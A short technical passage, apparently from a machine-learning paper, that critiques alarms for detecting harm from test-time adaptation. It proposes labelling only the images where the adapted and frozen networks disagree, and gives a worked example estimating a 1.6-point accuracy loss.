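Schirmer and colleagues' alarm compares the adapted network's performance with the original network's performance on *source* data, so it doesn't show whether adaptation caused the problem. Adaptation can greatly improve accuracy on heavily corrupted images and still trigger the alarm, because accuracy remains far below its level on clean images. A one-point loss from adaptation would usually stay within the alarm's tolerance. AETTA could estimate the accuracy of both an adapted and a frozen copy, but its average errors of 5 to 10 points are larger than most of the differences between the two seen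 on natural shifts.

Directly comparing the accuracy of the adapted and frozen copies requires some labels, but only for images on which they disagree. If they disagree on 8% of the stream, and in a labelled sample of those images the adapted copy is right on 30% and the frozen copy on 50%, adaptation lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.
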